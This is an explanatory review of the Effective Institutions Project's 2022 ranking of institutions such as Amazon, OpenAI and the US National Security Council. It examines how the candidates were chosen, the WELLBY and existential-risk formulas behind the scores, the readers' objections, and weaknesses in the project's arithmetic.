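# The Effective Institutions Project's 2022 Ranking of Institutions Worth Improving

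## What the analysis asked and which institutions it named

"A Landscape Analysis of Institutional Improvement Opportunities" ranks the world's institutions by how much good might come of helping them make better decisions. Its lead author was Ian David Moss, a consultant to foundations, government agencies and large charities. He wrote it for the Effective Institutions Project, a working group that looks for ways to improve how powerful organizations make decisions. Moss posted it on 21 March 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement whose members use evidence, and often arithmetic, to try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The thirteen top-ranked institutions included Amazon, the US National Security Council and OpenAI, which then had about 250 people.

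### Origins and resources

Effective altruists have been interested in improving institutional decision-making since at least 2017, when the careers organization 80,000 Hours published a profile by Jess Whittlestone that listed it among the most pressing problems a person could work on. The profile singled out "key institutions" but did not specify what made an institution key. On 28 December 2020, Moss, Green and Clayton (2020) announced an all-volunteer working group in *Improving Institutional Decision-Making* to take the matter further. The group's first planned research project, "The Most Important Institutions in the World", was meant to produce a formal rubric for ranking them. The group later took the name Effective Institutions Project.

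The group asked the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that support the effective altruism movement, for $70,000. According to the fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, it gave $20,417, enough for Moss to work part-time for three or four months on a framework for the ranking. Max Daniel, the fund manager who wrote that entry, had real doubts about the whole area. He thought that in many cases "literally no one in the world has a good ..." to whether a given improvement at a given institution would leave the world better or worse off.

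In *May-August 2021*, Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) reported a second grant of $25,000 for five months to complete the list of key institutions. Moss was referring to this grant when telling a reader that the team had put the analysis together "essentially on a $25k grant". That figure is only an approximate budget, because part of the grant went to a review of research on decision-making and to running online discussion spaces, while the Packard Foundation and private donors also contributed to the analysis. The team estimated that the work took 250 to 300 hours across everybody involved, or six to eight weeks of full-time work for one person.

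### Three questions and the terms behind them

The team asked which of the world's institutions offer the greatest opportunities to improve life on Earth, now and far into the future. It also asked whether those opportunities are concentrated in a few institutions or spread across many, and how much the answers differ between people who care most about the near term and people who care most about the distant future.

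The definitions come from the framework the Effective Institutions Project published in August 2021. An institution is a formally organized group of people, usually within a legal entity. The term includes ministries, companies, foundations and UN agencies, but not "the media" or "the public". Decision-making covers everything an institution controls that leads to its actions, from setting its basic purpose to running a programme day to day.

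Under that definition, an institution can improve its decisions in two ways. It can adopt better goals, for instance by taking account of everyone its choices affect instead of only its most powerful or visible stakeholders. Or it can get better at pursuing its existing goals, for instance by giving issues attention in proportion to the stakes, considering more options before choosing, or forecasting more accurately. A hazard of the second way, noted in the framework, is that a more competent institution with bad goals does more damage. In the grant report, Daniel did not know whether it would be good news if the US Department of Defense became more rational at forecasting progress in artificial intelligence.

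The team compared institutions in two ways. The ten-year view ranks them by their effect on human wellbeing over the next decade, counted in wellbeing-adjusted life years, or WELLBYs. Health economists have long used a unit that weights each year of life by a person's health, and the WELLBY extends this to life satisfaction and other things that make a life go well. The hundred-year view ranks institutions by how much existential risk could fall over the next century if they made better decisions. Existential risk is the risk of an event that permanently and drastically reduces humanity's potential, including extinction.

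People in effective altruism call the first outlook neartermist and the second longtermist. Longtermists argue that far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so the best actions are mostly those that turn out best in the very long run. Nobody can add up costs and benefits for all those people, so longtermists use existential risk reduction as a proxy. They reason that a catastrophe with no recovery would prevent whatever good the future might hold.

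The framework also contained two formulas. The specific-strategy model is for judging one concrete plan at one institution, including the chance that the plan backfires. The generic-strategy model is for estimating the most the world might gain if somebody found a good plan. It can be used to compare dozens of institutions that the researchers know only in outline, and the 2022 ranking is based on it. Two of its inputs are tractability, which is how far a well-designed effort could improve an institution's decisions, and neglectedness, which is the share of that improvement that other reformers would not bring about anyway.

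### The thirteen institutions

Millions of organizations fit the definition. The team narrowed them down using existing lists, an expert survey and written profiles, then ran the model on 41. A small group of institutions accounted for most of the estimated benefit on both views. Seven institutions were in the top ten on both, an overlap the team had not expected.

| Place in the ranking | Institutions |
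|---|---|
| Top ten on both views | Amazon; the Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party; DeepMind; Meta; OpenAI; the Executive Office of the US President; the US National Security Council |
| Top ten on the ten-year view only | Google; the State Council of China; the World Health Organization |
| Top ten on the hundred-year view only | Alphabet; the European Union; the US Congress |

The authors did not rank the institutions within either list of ten. Their summary lists six institutions common to both, while the full post lists seven. The difference arises because the summary covers Chinese institutions separately, as places where Chinese citizens and organizations might have opportunities.

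#### The AI developers

The Effective Institutions Project included OpenAI and DeepMind on its hundred-year list because it considered them the two major laboratories working explicitly towards artificial general intelligence, a system that can do intellectual tasks at least as well as people across many domains. It wrote that such a system would be the most powerful technology ever created and could escape human control if its designers made mistakes. Both laboratories also made the ten-year list because the project expected their products to come into wide and consequential use within the decade.

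OpenAI's small size and altruistic origin also counted in its favour. It was the youngest and smallest of the thirteen institutions, and it had begun in 2015 as a nonprofit, which still owned the company and "ostensibly" governed it. The authors thought this would leave it more open to feedback and changes of course than a large, established institution. OpenAI also had personal ties to Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker close to effective altruism that had given it $30 million. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, had joined OpenAI's board as a result of the grant, and Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, later took over his seat.

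The same entry also contains reasons to doubt its claim that OpenAI would be easy to steer. OpenAI had shifted from research that makes AI safe towards research that makes it more capable, and several of its leading safety researchers had left in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic. The Effective Institutions Project called OpenAI's direction "less clear and more controversial" than before.

DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had largely kept its independence in making decisions, and many people with links to effective altruism worked there or with it. The authors saw Google as a threat to that independence. Google had taken direct control of DeepMind's health division in 2018, and press reports in May 2021 suggested that a Google review council would take over ethical oversight of its AI research. Useful influence at DeepMind would therefore mean making sure that its concern for ethics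 and safety kept shaping products and was not reduced to a "public relations fig leaf".

Alphabet, the holding company that owns Google and DeepMind, made the hundred-year list because its formal governance could become pivotal if DeepMind's technology came to matter geopolitically. The Effective Institutions Project found little evidence that Alphabet made important decisions of its own beyond mergers and acquisitions.

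Google itself made only the ten-year list. Billions of people use its products, and a change to search rankings or YouTube's recommendations could raise or lower the quality of life of millions. Google ranked lower on the hundred-year view because its in-house AI division, Google Brain, was pursuing general intelligence less explicitly than some rivals. The authors added that this "could easily change".

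#### The bodies that could govern AI

The Executive Office of the President is the group of offices that advises the US president and oversees the federal bureaucracy. The stakes are high because the president commands the armed forces, issues executive orders, negotiates treaties and can invoke emergency powers. The office also ranked higher because it changes readily. Each new president has wide discretion over the agenda and the choice of advisers, and appointments run through personal networks, which gives outsiders a way in. One reader, who worked in AI governance, replied that the next administration can undo a reform as easily as the last one adopted it. That is a fair objection, and a serious one for anyone counting benefits over a hundred years.

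The National Security Council is formally part of the Executive Office of the President, but the team ranked it separately. The authors described it as the only forum where all the relevant national security agencies meet and the president hears a range of options. Its staff numbers only in the low hundreds, which makes it unusually flexible for a body with access to enormous resources. It had led the US response to Ebola from 2014 to 2016, and the authors could imagine it adding a portfolio for AI risk, so that planning done in quiet years might help in a crisis.

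Congress, by contrast, has vast formal powers that it rarely manages to use. It sets the federal budget and can legislate on almost anything, but because of veto points and polarization it struggles to fund the government for more than a few months at a time. The authors kept it on the hundred-year list because existential risk was less politicized than most subjects, and they suggested a cross-party "future generations" caucus modelled on one in the UK.

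The European Union's influence comes through the Brussels effect, the tendency of its rules to spread abroad, as its data privacy regulation did. It is not a major military power and has no leading laboratory pursuing artificial general intelligence. In 2022 it was drafting what the authors expected to be the first government policy on general-purpose AI systems. They also thought the EU paid more attention to catastrophic risks than most large governments do.

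The team picked two Chinese institutions, the Politburo, which is the Communist Party's top policymaking body, and the State Council, which is the state's cabinet. The Politburo has near-total control over policy in a country of 1.4 billion people. It has few staff in some areas, so it takes advice from Chinese think tanks and academics, which the team considered an "extremely narrow but potentially viable" route for outside ideas on climate change, biological risks and AI safety. The State Council was in the ten-year ranking because of its hold on the Chinese economy. It was also China's chief regulator of AI and sought expert advice more actively than other Chinese bodies, but in an AI emergency or a great-power conflict it would probably just carry out the Politburo's orders. For both institutions, the team expected people and organizations inside China to be better placed than foreigners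 to try to improve them.

#### Amazon, Meta and the World Health Organization

The case for improving Amazon rests on how much else depends on it. A long failure of its cloud computing business could disrupt essential services, and the company was likely to become a major AI developer. The authors also noticed that Amazon was neglected, with few reformers from effective altruism present there, which made it "perhaps a prime growth market".

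Meta's inclusion is harder to justify on that basis. It had 3.5 billion users, its mostly automated choices about what to promote or suppress had political consequences around the world, and it ran a strong AI laboratory. But regulators, journalists and its own employees had already pressed it hard, and its leaders had mostly accepted the pressure as a normal part of doing business. The authors conceded that it "remains to be seen" how much more anybody could achieve.

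The World Health Organization works directly with health officials in more than 150 countries, and COVID-19 had created an opportunity to reform it. It did not make the hundred-year list because the team relied on risk estimates in which pandemics were much less likely than AI to end civilization. Pandemics that kill a great many people without ending civilization still count fully on the ten-year view.

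Nearly all of the seven shared institutions would be central to developing or governing advanced AI. The authors warned against reading too much into this for the ten-year list, because the big technology companies' scores there owed as much to their existing products and logistics as to their AI research. They also noted that six of the thirteen were technology companies less than thirty years old. Any of them might disappear or become much less important within the hundred years.

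### Whether Amazon and Congress belong on one list

A reader questioned whether Amazon and Congress were comparable, asking what makes both of them institutions and what use a category containing both would be. In a follow-up, the reader wrote that institutions may differ in how much power they have, with the US president perhaps orders of magnitude more powerful than the Gates Foundation. The reader added that they also differ in the kind of power they have, because the president has more power than Mark Zuckerberg, yet Meta can reach people's minds in ways the US government cannot. The reader suspected that the project would end up with separate advice for each institution and little that applied to all.

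Moss replied that there is "nothing particularly weird" about grouping companies with government bodies, because both fit the definition of institutions as formally organized groups of people with legal entities around them. Moss added that narrowing the field would not help much, since technology companies also differ enormously in size and capability. Separate advice had always been the plan. Moss believed institutions share some features and problems, but that finding the best ways to change them takes a highly tailored approach.

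Amazon and Congress can both fit the definition, but scoring them against each other depends on the two outcome measures. If better decisions at either institution would change the number of WELLBYs, or the chance of catastrophe, then the two are comparable in the way a hospital and a road-safety campaign are. Whether the team could estimate those effects is a separate and much harder question. Congress had been a borderline case since the 2020 announcement, in which Moss and colleagues defined key institutions as "centrally managed bodies" and left open whether legislatures qualified.

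The authors also deliberately considered a wide range of institutions. They argued that most reformers specialize in one issue, audience or product, such as climate policy, the politicians of one country, or forecasting tools, and that few if any begin by asking where in the world the largest opportunity lies. Their "system-centered" approach requires comparing institutions as different as Amazon and Congress, and they meant it to complement the specialists' work.

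### The warning against acting on the list

The authors recommended more research on the institutions to find out which strategies, if any, would reliably help and at what cost. They said readers should not treat the list as a recommendation to start work on these institutions immediately. The generic-strategy model gives something like an upper bound on what engagement could achieve, and it leaves out the details of any real campaign, including the risk of accidental harm.

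The analysis gave a few speculative examples of interventions, such as setting up a unit within the National Security Council for existential risks from new technologies, or making sure that Alphabet's board was well educated about AI safety. The reader who had raised the comparison between Amazon and Congress asked how anyone would educate that board. Moss replied that specific interventions were largely out of scope for a preliminary analysis and would come later in the year.

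## How candidates were found: lists, commissions, experts and profiles

Moss's team could not score millions of organizations, so it needed what the Effective Institutions Project called a "not-completely-arbitrary way" to narrow them down. It compiled a long list of 1,207 institutions, then used an inventory of global commissions and a survey of experts to help choose a short list of 77. Volunteers wrote profiles of 41 of those, and only these 41 could appear in the ranking. The team had also planned to combine other people's lists of the world's most important institutions, but it found none that covered all sectors.

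### The long list

The team started from existing lists, most of which covered one kind of institution. It combined the notable employers listed by 80,000 Hours and by UNJobs, a site that lists jobs at international organizations, with the largest private foundations, the top-ranked universities, the Fortune 100 companies and the firms that spend most on research and development. After deleting duplicates and irrelevant entries, it added government agencies and political parties, and made sure it had covered the nuclear powers and the largest countries by population or GDP. It also asked contacts to suggest powerful institutions in Latin America, Africa and Asia, because it worried about missing them.

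The team used the long list of 1,207 names as a starting point and a reference, but the rule for getting onto the short list counted only survey nominations and seats on commissions. Being on the long list didn't count, so a university or manufacturer could be on it without reaching the short list.

### Who sits on global commissions

Kartik Sharma and Hannah Gillis had catalogued 55 global commissions from 2016 to 2021, on subjects ranging from land use to media freedom, and recorded which institutions the members came from. The Effective Institutions Project used these affiliations as a proxy for the institutions' importance. The most common affiliations were the United Nations, the World Bank, Oxfam International, the African Union, the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation and the World Economic Forum.

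Sharma and Gillis did this work for another such body, the Global Commission on Evidence to Address Societal Challenges. John Lavis, who helped lead it, also advised Moss's group. The Evidence Commission (2022) ran a thematic analysis of recommendations from 48 earlier commissions, and according to On Think Tanks' *Highlights from the Evidence Commission Report 2022*, its members then drew up their own. The record of members' affiliations looks like a by-product of that research and probably wasn't designed to measure power.

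The count of commission affiliations is also a skewed proxy. According to Stone and Schmider (2024), in *Expert knowledge for global pandemic policy*, global commissions have usually been associated with joint initiatives of governments and international organizations, and new ones formed quickly in 2020 and 2021 to gather evidence on COVID-19. A count covering those years will favour UN bodies, development banks and large charities. A member of the Politburo or an engineer at DeepMind is unlikely to join an international panel on land use, however much their decisions matter. None of the six most common affiliations were among the top thirteen institutions, although the African Union scored high when the team left extreme scenarios out of the model.

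### The expert survey

The team sent a short survey to 92 people, including scholars of institutions, retired politicians and diplomats, foundation executives, NGO leaders, senior consultants and journalists. The team asked each person to nominate at least five institutions that were "among the most powerful or influential in the world" and to explain their choices. They could also suggest other people to survey.

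Thirty replied, and 25 of them agreed to be named. They included Roya Rahmani, a former Afghan ambassador to the United States; Dana Priest, who had long covered national security for the *Washington Post*; John-Arne Røttingen, Norway's ambassador for global health; and Carl Shulman, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who also advised Open Philanthropy.

The US presidency or executive branch, Congress, Meta, and the Chinese Communist Party or Chinese government each received mentions from more than a third of respondents. Alphabet (mostly for Google and DeepMind), the Gates Foundation, the United Nations in general, and the UN Security Council each received mentions from at least five people.

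The Effective Institutions Project was surprised that respondents with such different backgrounds agreed this much. The agreement is less surprising given the question, since most people who follow the news would list the American presidency and the Chinese government among the world's most powerful institutions. One reader of the post thought the importance of the top institutions "self-evident".

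The respondents were also less independent of one another than their job titles suggest. Of the 18 people thanked in the acknowledgements for suggesting experts to contact, 13 are among the 25 named respondents. People tend to recommend others whose work they know. More than half of the 25 worked, or had worked, at American universities, think tanks, foundations or media outlets. Eight of the thirteen institutions in the final ranking are technology companies or Chinese institutions, but no named respondent listed either kind as an affiliation.

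One reader was more interested in longtermists' views on which institutions mattered and wanted more of them among the respondents. Moss replied that the mix was intentional. About a third of respondents, roughly ten people, had some connection to effective altruism or longtermism, and Moss wanted the rest to come from a wide range of regions and policy fields. People in effective altruism also tend to be early in their careers, so fewer of them have worked inside important institutions or know people who can share non-public information. Moss invited some very senior and retired people to make up for this and expected their answers to differ more than they did. Both groups mostly named the same institutions.

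Adding longtermists would probably have changed little unless the team had also changed its question. Longtermists might well have had unusual views about which institutions could prevent an existential catastrophe, but the team asked only which institutions were powerful.

### The short list and what it left out

Any institution with at least two nominations in the survey, or members on at least four of the commissions, went on the short list. The team then added a few that met neither test but seemed important. Two nominations is a low threshold, since thirty people naming at least five institutions each would produce at least 150 nominations.

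Some institutions were on the list alongside their subdivisions. To avoid counting the same benefit twice, the team tried to credit a parent institution only with its direct influence over the subdivision, such as the power to choose its leader.

The team sorted the 77 institutions into three tiers of priority, then profiled all of the top tier and 77% of the second. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker with ties to OpenAI, was not profiled. A reader asked why the team had not considered it or FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was then a major donor to effective altruist causes. Moss replied that Open Philanthropy had been on the short list but only in the third tier. Moss thought that just one respondent had named it. If so, it had missed the threshold for nominations, and the team had probably added it themselves.

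Nobody in the survey had named FTX, which Moss called "an interesting oversight". Moss doubted that either funder would have reached the top thirteen, though with less confidence about FTX. Moss gave two reasons: there was little room to improve them beyond what would happen anyway, and funders are usually at least one step removed from the decisions that matter most. Moss intended to include both next time. FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted its founder of fraud, so the first reason now looks weak for FTX. The second reason is better, but it is still a judgement about how the funders would have scored, because the team had not scored them.

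A chemical engineer who read the post objected that the top institutions were nearly all government bodies and technology companies, and that "whole classes of organisations and institutions with huge impact" were missing. Even if each institution on the list was more important than any one of the missing ones, the engineer argued, reformers should not necessarily concentrate on those types, especially as several of them might be very hard to influence. The engineer wondered what historians, geologists, teachers or lawyers would suggest.

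This objection has some force, because there were few ways onto the short list. The long list drew on rankings of all kinds of universities, foundations and large companies, so it must have included many of the missing classes. But an institution could reach the short list only if two experts thought of it when considering global power, if its people sat on several commissions, or if the team noticed it. The Effective Institutions Project planned to profile institutions it had not yet investigated, partly to make sure it was not "accidentally focusing on too narrow a set of pathways".

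### The profiles

Thirteen people, including Moss, researched and wrote the profiles. Each profile was three to five pages long and described how the institution was organized, how it affected people's lives in ordinary times and in extreme scenarios, where it was heading, and how capable it was of changing. Moss and three other team members later used the profiles to make estimates for the model.

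The team graded the profiles by how much confidence they deserved. A Basic profile came from desk research by somebody with no special knowledge of the subject. An Enhanced profile had a knowledgeable author or a review by an outside expert, so it might not have had any outside review. A Robust profile needed reviews by several outside experts. Of the 41 profiles, 24 were Basic, 17 were Enhanced and none was Robust.

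This is a modest basis for comparing the European Union with Amazon. The whole project took at most 300 hours, including the long list, the survey, the model and the writing. Even if the team had spent all of that time on profiles, it would have had a little over seven hours for each institution. That is enough time to summarize what is publicly known about the National Security Council, but not to find out how its staff settle a disagreement or which of its habits a new adviser could change.

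### Whether the profiles captured capacity for change

Moss listed some of the prompts the volunteers had used. They were to find out how an institution makes decisions, who has ultimate authority and who has practical authority, and how and under what circumstances it changes its priorities and ways of operating. They were also to consider whether anybody could influence a subdivision if the leadership or culture resisted change, and whether the institution would become more or less important over ten years and over a hundred, noting possible mergers or splits.

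The reader who worked in AI governance saw little of this in the published summaries. The case for each institution seemed to rest mainly on its impact. Where the summaries discussed openness to change, the evidence seemed to be contacts, such as the effective altruists working at DeepMind or the think tanks that advise the Politburo. The reader argued that an institution's capacity for change depends on many other things, including its culture, internal systems and market pressures. The reader also asked why Meta, whose leaders had resisted their own employees' campaigns, was near the top if the team had taken capacity for change seriously. Another reader found the importance of the institutions clear from the post, but thought that most of the reasoning about tractability and neglectedness was in the model.

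Moss answered that the researchers had considered these things, "although not to the level of detail or precision that would be ideal". An outsider could not tell whether the Meta employees' campaign was hopeless or had made the next attempt much more likely to succeed. Finding out would require getting to know the company very well, and one purpose of the ranking was to decide which institutions deserved that effort. Moss conceded that the estimates of tractability and neglectedness were "pretty fuzzy" for most institutions.

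When the team lacked specific evidence about an institution, it assumed that size, bureaucracy and social distance from effective altruism would each make the institution harder to influence. Moss acknowledged that the team might have underestimated the difficulty, but suspected that the reader was overestimating it, and mentioned sharing seven LinkedIn connections with the US president's chief of staff.

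The reader's argument is stronger. Seven shared connections might get somebody a meeting, but they are weak evidence of whether the White House would decide anything differently afterwards. The default assumption has the same weakness because it makes an institution look easier to change when effective altruists know people there, and this presumably helped OpenAI and DeepMind.

The same reader thought the team should have talked earlier to people who had worked for change inside governments and large technology companies. These people could have helped choose what to study and judge whether the results would be useful. Without them, the next stage of research might disappoint, because outsiders would struggle to reach the inner circles where they could learn how to make a difference. Moss agreed that more of this would have helped, but pointed out that the project team included one person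 each at a big technology company on the list, the World Bank and a leading consulting firm, plus a couple of UK government employees, and that one adviser chaired an external working group at the World Health Organization. That is respectable for a project with so little money, but it amounts to inside access at two of the thirteen top institutions.

### Power and openness to change

Eight of the thirteen top institutions were also among those that survey respondents named most often. Respondents had considered only power, while the model also included how far an institution could change and how much of that change would happen anyway. Because the two lists overlapped so much, the Effective Institutions Project thought it made sense to start with the most powerful institutions rather than the most accessible ones. It still expected that a good project at a less powerful institution would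 sometimes be better than a harder project at a top one.

The overlap only weakly supports that lesson, because the survey helped decide which institutions the model scored. Two nominations guaranteed a place on the short list, while an obscure institution that was easy to reform had almost no chance of being included. A reader who noticed this suggested running the model on a few institutions not seen as powerful, such as university career services or the unit that implements the Biological Weapons Convention, to see how they compared.

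The overlap still provides some information, because the institutions named most often did not rank near the bottom of the 41, as they could have if they had seemed difficult enough to change. But the team knew least about openness to change, so the result mostly reflects how heavily its estimates weighted scale.

The figure of eight also depends on how one counts. The Effective Institutions Project did not name the eight, but they are most likely the Executive Office of the President, Congress, the Politburo, the State Council, Meta, Alphabet, Google and DeepMind. That treats one survey answer about China as two institutions and one about Alphabet as three, so all eight matches come from five popular answers. The Gates Foundation, the United Nations and the Security Council were also popular answers, but none reached the top thirteen. On this count, the ranking added Amazon, OpenAI, the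 European Union, the World Health Organization and the National Security Council to the survey's favourites. The National Security Council is part of the executive branch, which more than a third of respondents had already named.

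## The quantitative model and what its numbers support

The generic-strategy model behind the ranking had more than 1,700 variables, or about 40 for each institution, but its structure can be written in two lines. The Effective Institutions Project had set out that structure in the August 2021 framework as two lists of questions, one for each view.

### The two formulas

The ten-year version starts with T, the number of WELLBYs at stake in a typical year. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction, on a 0–10 scale, for one person for one year. "At stake" means the difference between the institution's best and worst plausible performance, and an estimate to the nearest order of magnitude is enough. E is the same difference in an extreme year, when the institution's decisions matter about as much as they ever could, as the US military's would in a nuclear conflict. n is the expected number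 of extreme years in the next ten, so a 1% chance each year makes n equal to 0.1.

The estimator then scores the institution's average performance over the decade on a 100-point scale, once with no special effort to improve it (b) and once with a "massive and well-designed (yet realistic)" effort (q). The variable a is the share of the improvement that other reformers would achieve anyway.

WELLBYs gained = [(10 − n) × T + n × E] × (q − b)/100 × (1 − a)

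For the hundred-year version, the estimator lists the catastrophes that the institution could affect, with an allowance for risks nobody has identified yet. The estimator gives each one a probability over the next century (*p*) and a share of that probability that the institution could influence (*s*), then multiplies each pair and adds up the results. The next factor, *i*, is the amount by which better decisions would improve the outcome if humanity's fate ever depended on the institution, and *a* means the same as before.

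Risk removed = (p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …) × i × (1 − a)

In both formulas, the first bracket measures importance, and the other two factors are tractability and neglectedness. The model multiplies all three, so if the estimate of tractability is ten times too high, the result is also ten times too high, even if the other two estimates are accurate.

### A worked example

The framework applied the hundred-year version to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and oversees food safety. Its probabilities came from *Database of existential risk estimates* (2020), a collection of other people's estimates that Michael Aird compiled while working with the research group Convergence Analysis. The people who built the framework guessed the FDA's influence themselves.

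| Risk | Probability over the century | Share the FDA could influence | Risk that depends on the FDA, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | 0.0002% to 3% | 0.1% to 5% | 0.15 percentage points |
| Collapse of the food system | 0.005% to 1% | 0.01% to 0.5% | 0.005 percentage points |
| Everything else | 1% to 16% | 0.001% to 0.1% | 0.016 percentage points |

The last column adds up to 0.171 percentage points, or about a 1-in-600 chance that the FDA's actions decide humanity's future. The authors guessed that better decisions could remove 60% of this, because the FDA already wants to do well in emergencies and fairly simple measures, such as better scenario planning, would help. They also guessed that other reformers would achieve half of the improvement anyway. Multiplying 0.171 by 0.6 and then by 0.5 gives an upper bound of about 0.05 percentage points.

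The Effective Institutions Project thought a much smaller figure was more likely, but its arithmetic is inconsistent. It called a 1-in-10,000 chance of the FDA deciding humanity's future more plausible than 1 in 600. One in 10,000 is 0.01 percentage points, which the same two factors reduce to 0.003. But the Project gave the likelier result as 0.0001 to 0.001 points, so even the top of its range is three times too low. The error may be in the 1-in-10,000 figure. The Project's lowest estimate of the risk that depends on the FDA was 0.00001 points, and applying the two factors to the logarithmic midpoint between that and 0.171 gives about 0.0004, which is within its range.

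A factor of three hardly matters when the highest estimate is about 17,000 times the lowest. The paper works this example by hand but recommends Monte Carlo simulation for estimates this uncertain. Such a simulation draws each input at random from its range many times and shows how far the results spread. The estimates for the 2022 ranking were also probabilistic, and the Effective Institutions Project described their confidence intervals as "very large".

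### The headline numbers

The team put total existential risk over the next century at 8%, based on an "eyeball synthesis" of Aird's database. It estimated that well-funded efforts at the 41 institutions could reduce this by up to 1.2 percentage points, or 15% of the total. The top ten institutions accounted for over 70% of that reduction, which probably explains the summary's claim that a donor could eliminate as much as one-tenth of all existential risk.

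The team estimated that successful efforts at the top ten institutions could be worth between 900 million and 7 billion WELLBYs over a ten-year horizon. They equated the upper figure with saving about 30 million lives. Shared equally among everyone alive, it would raise each person's life satisfaction by a little under 0.1 points for the whole decade.

The Effective Institutions Project also estimated that the work would be 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the top charities of GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar. The team imagined spending $100 million on each of ten institutions, or $1 billion in total. Producing 900 million WELLBYs with that money would cost about $1.11 per WELLBY, and producing 7 billion would cost about 14 cents per WELLBY. The framework's benchmark for anti-malaria charities was $25 per WELLBY, so the multiples are about 23 and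 175, which round to 20 and 200.

The $25 is also uncertain, with a range of roughly $12 to $67 in the framework's own calculations. A bigger problem is that the comparison is between an upper bound on what one kind of spending could achieve and an estimate of what the other kind does achieve.

The framework's other case study suggests how large that difference can be. The Effective Altruism Foundation campaigned in Zürich for a ballot initiative on the city's foreign aid, and 70% of voters backed a modified version in 2019. The measure roughly doubled the aid budget, to about $8 million a year, and required the city to consider cost-effectiveness. The Effective Institutions Project assessed the campaign with its specific-strategy model, using the foundation's earlier estimate of a 9% chance of success. The median result was 1,600 WELLBYs for every $100,000 spent, compared with 4,000 for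 anti-malaria charities. A city ballot initiative is a poor guide to work on the White House, but the framework's hypothetical campaigns looked at least 20 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities, and its one real campaign looked less than half as cost-effective as them.

### What a billion dollars would buy

The post's summary gave the cost as $100 million a year, so a reader named David asked what the total budget was. If spending that much for ten years reduced existential risk by about one percentage point, $1 billion would buy a reduction of about 100 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). But the team's spreadsheet described a century-long effort, and elsewhere the post seemed to allot $100 million a year to each institution. Ten institutions at that rate would cost $100 billion over the century, and $1 billion would buy only about 1 basis point. David pointed out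 that this lower figure was in line with other people's estimates of the cost of reducing existential risk.

Moss replied that 100 basis points was the correct reading, if the estimates for each institution were of the right order of magnitude. The model assumed a one-time commitment of $100 million to a single institution, perhaps paid over several years, and counted effects over a hundred years. The figure of $100 million a year was for a donor working on several institutions. David called this "quite optimistic".

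David's own example shows that the model is optimistic. As David reads the spreadsheet, the effort would halve the existential risk from the Executive Office of the President, but 40% of that improvement would have happened anyway, leaving a net gain of 0.135 percentage points. The team must therefore have attributed about 0.45 percentage points of risk to the office. By Moss's account, a single payment of $100 million would halve that risk, even though the office's occupants change every four or eight years.

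David's reading also fits the framework better, because its tractability question covers everything reformers might do between now and the moment when humanity's fate depends on the institution, and it sets no budget. Moss said the team had built the model mainly to compare institutions and had given less attention to absolute numbers, which readers should take with a "super-extra-giant grain of salt". Moss hoped to improve the cost estimates in a second edition.

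### Whether ten institutions hold most of the benefit

On both views, the ten highest-scoring institutions accounted for about 70% of the benefit the team estimated for all 41, compared with 24% if the benefit had been spread evenly. The Effective Institutions Project concluded that opportunities were "highly concentrated" in a few organizations. It said that this concentration and the agreement between the two views "strongly" supported its system-centered approach.

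A reader, Sam (weeatquince), thought the post gave no reason to believe in the concentration. Sam argued that powerful and prominent organizations are often harder to influence, so there might be better opportunities elsewhere. Moss answered that the model already accounted for this, though with a lot of uncertainty.

Sam also argued that the best way to influence a powerful institution may be to start with another one. Animal welfare campaigners, for example, won cage-free commitments from companies before they approached policymakers. Moss agreed but thought the early projects could count as part of a longer strategy aimed at the powerful institution, with funding from the same $100 million. This is a reasonable way to count them, but a strategy can include the smaller institution only if its planners already know about it.

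Sam's third objection was that spending $100 million to get university career services around the world to offer advice focused on doing good might achieve more than spending it on the US president's office. Moss conceded that even if a few institutions offered far more benefit than the rest, the best projects aimed at those few might not be better value than reforms spread across many organizations.

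Sam also suggested running the model on a few institutions not seen as powerful, while admitting that this would not be a very reliable test. Moss expected that scoring all 77 short-listed institutions would not lower the 70% figure much, and would have been surprised by a figure below 55%. For the figure to fall that low, the 36 unscored institutions would need to offer, on average, more than three-quarters as much benefit as the 31 scored institutions outside the top ten. This seems unlikely because the team had scored its highest priorities first, but the calculation provides little evidence about the millions of organizations that were never on the short list.

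Moss described confidence in the claim as "moderately low" and called it a working hypothesis. The post's language is much stronger, but the lower confidence is appropriate because estimation errors alone could produce this much concentration. If all 41 institutions offered the same benefit and the team's estimates were typically off by a factor of three or four in either direction, the ten most overestimated institutions would seem to hold roughly 70% of the total. Errors of that size are likely when people estimate the stakes only to an order of magnitude. The true benefits are surely unequal, since the White House affects far more people than most institutions do, but the 70% figure is poor evidence of how unequal they are.

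### Why the two views agree

Seven institutions were in the top ten on both views. Two unrelated rankings of 41 institutions would share two or three of their top ten by chance, so the overlap needs explaining.

Part of the explanation is that the ten-year score also includes catastrophes. An imaginary institution might have 10 million WELLBYs at stake in a typical year and 10 billion in an extreme one, with a 1% chance of the extreme scenario each year. Over ten years, the typical years would contribute 99 million WELLBYs and the extreme scenario 1 billion, about 91% of the total. For some institutions, the team's extreme scenario was an existential catastrophe or a severe but temporary global one. The team also gave institutions credit every year for planning that would help them in an extreme scenario. The Effective Institutions Project acknowledged that these choices explained at least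 some of the agreement.

The project still found it striking that many of the same institutions ranked highest in its lower-bound estimates, naming the US presidency, Google, Meta and the Politburo. Those four don't include OpenAI or DeepMind, and Google was not in the hundred-year top ten. The African Union scored high without extreme scenarios because Africa has 1.3 billion people and the organization is still taking shape.

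Both formulas also include tractability and neglectedness, which the same four people estimated from the same profiles. An institution they thought was unusually open to change would tend to rank higher on both lists.

Even where the agreement is real, it may not help a donor much. Someone with the ten-year view might want Meta to change its content moderation and recommendation algorithms to protect users' mental health, while someone with the hundred-year view would probably care more about its AI research. Those projects involve different people, and success in one might not advance the other.

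### The weight given to AI

AI dominated the hundred-year ranking because the estimates of AI risk in Aird's database were generally much higher than those for other risks. Halving the probability of an AI catastrophe in the formula would nearly halve the scores of OpenAI and DeepMind, which matter almost only because of AI, but would make little difference to the score of an institution that matters mostly because of pandemics or war.

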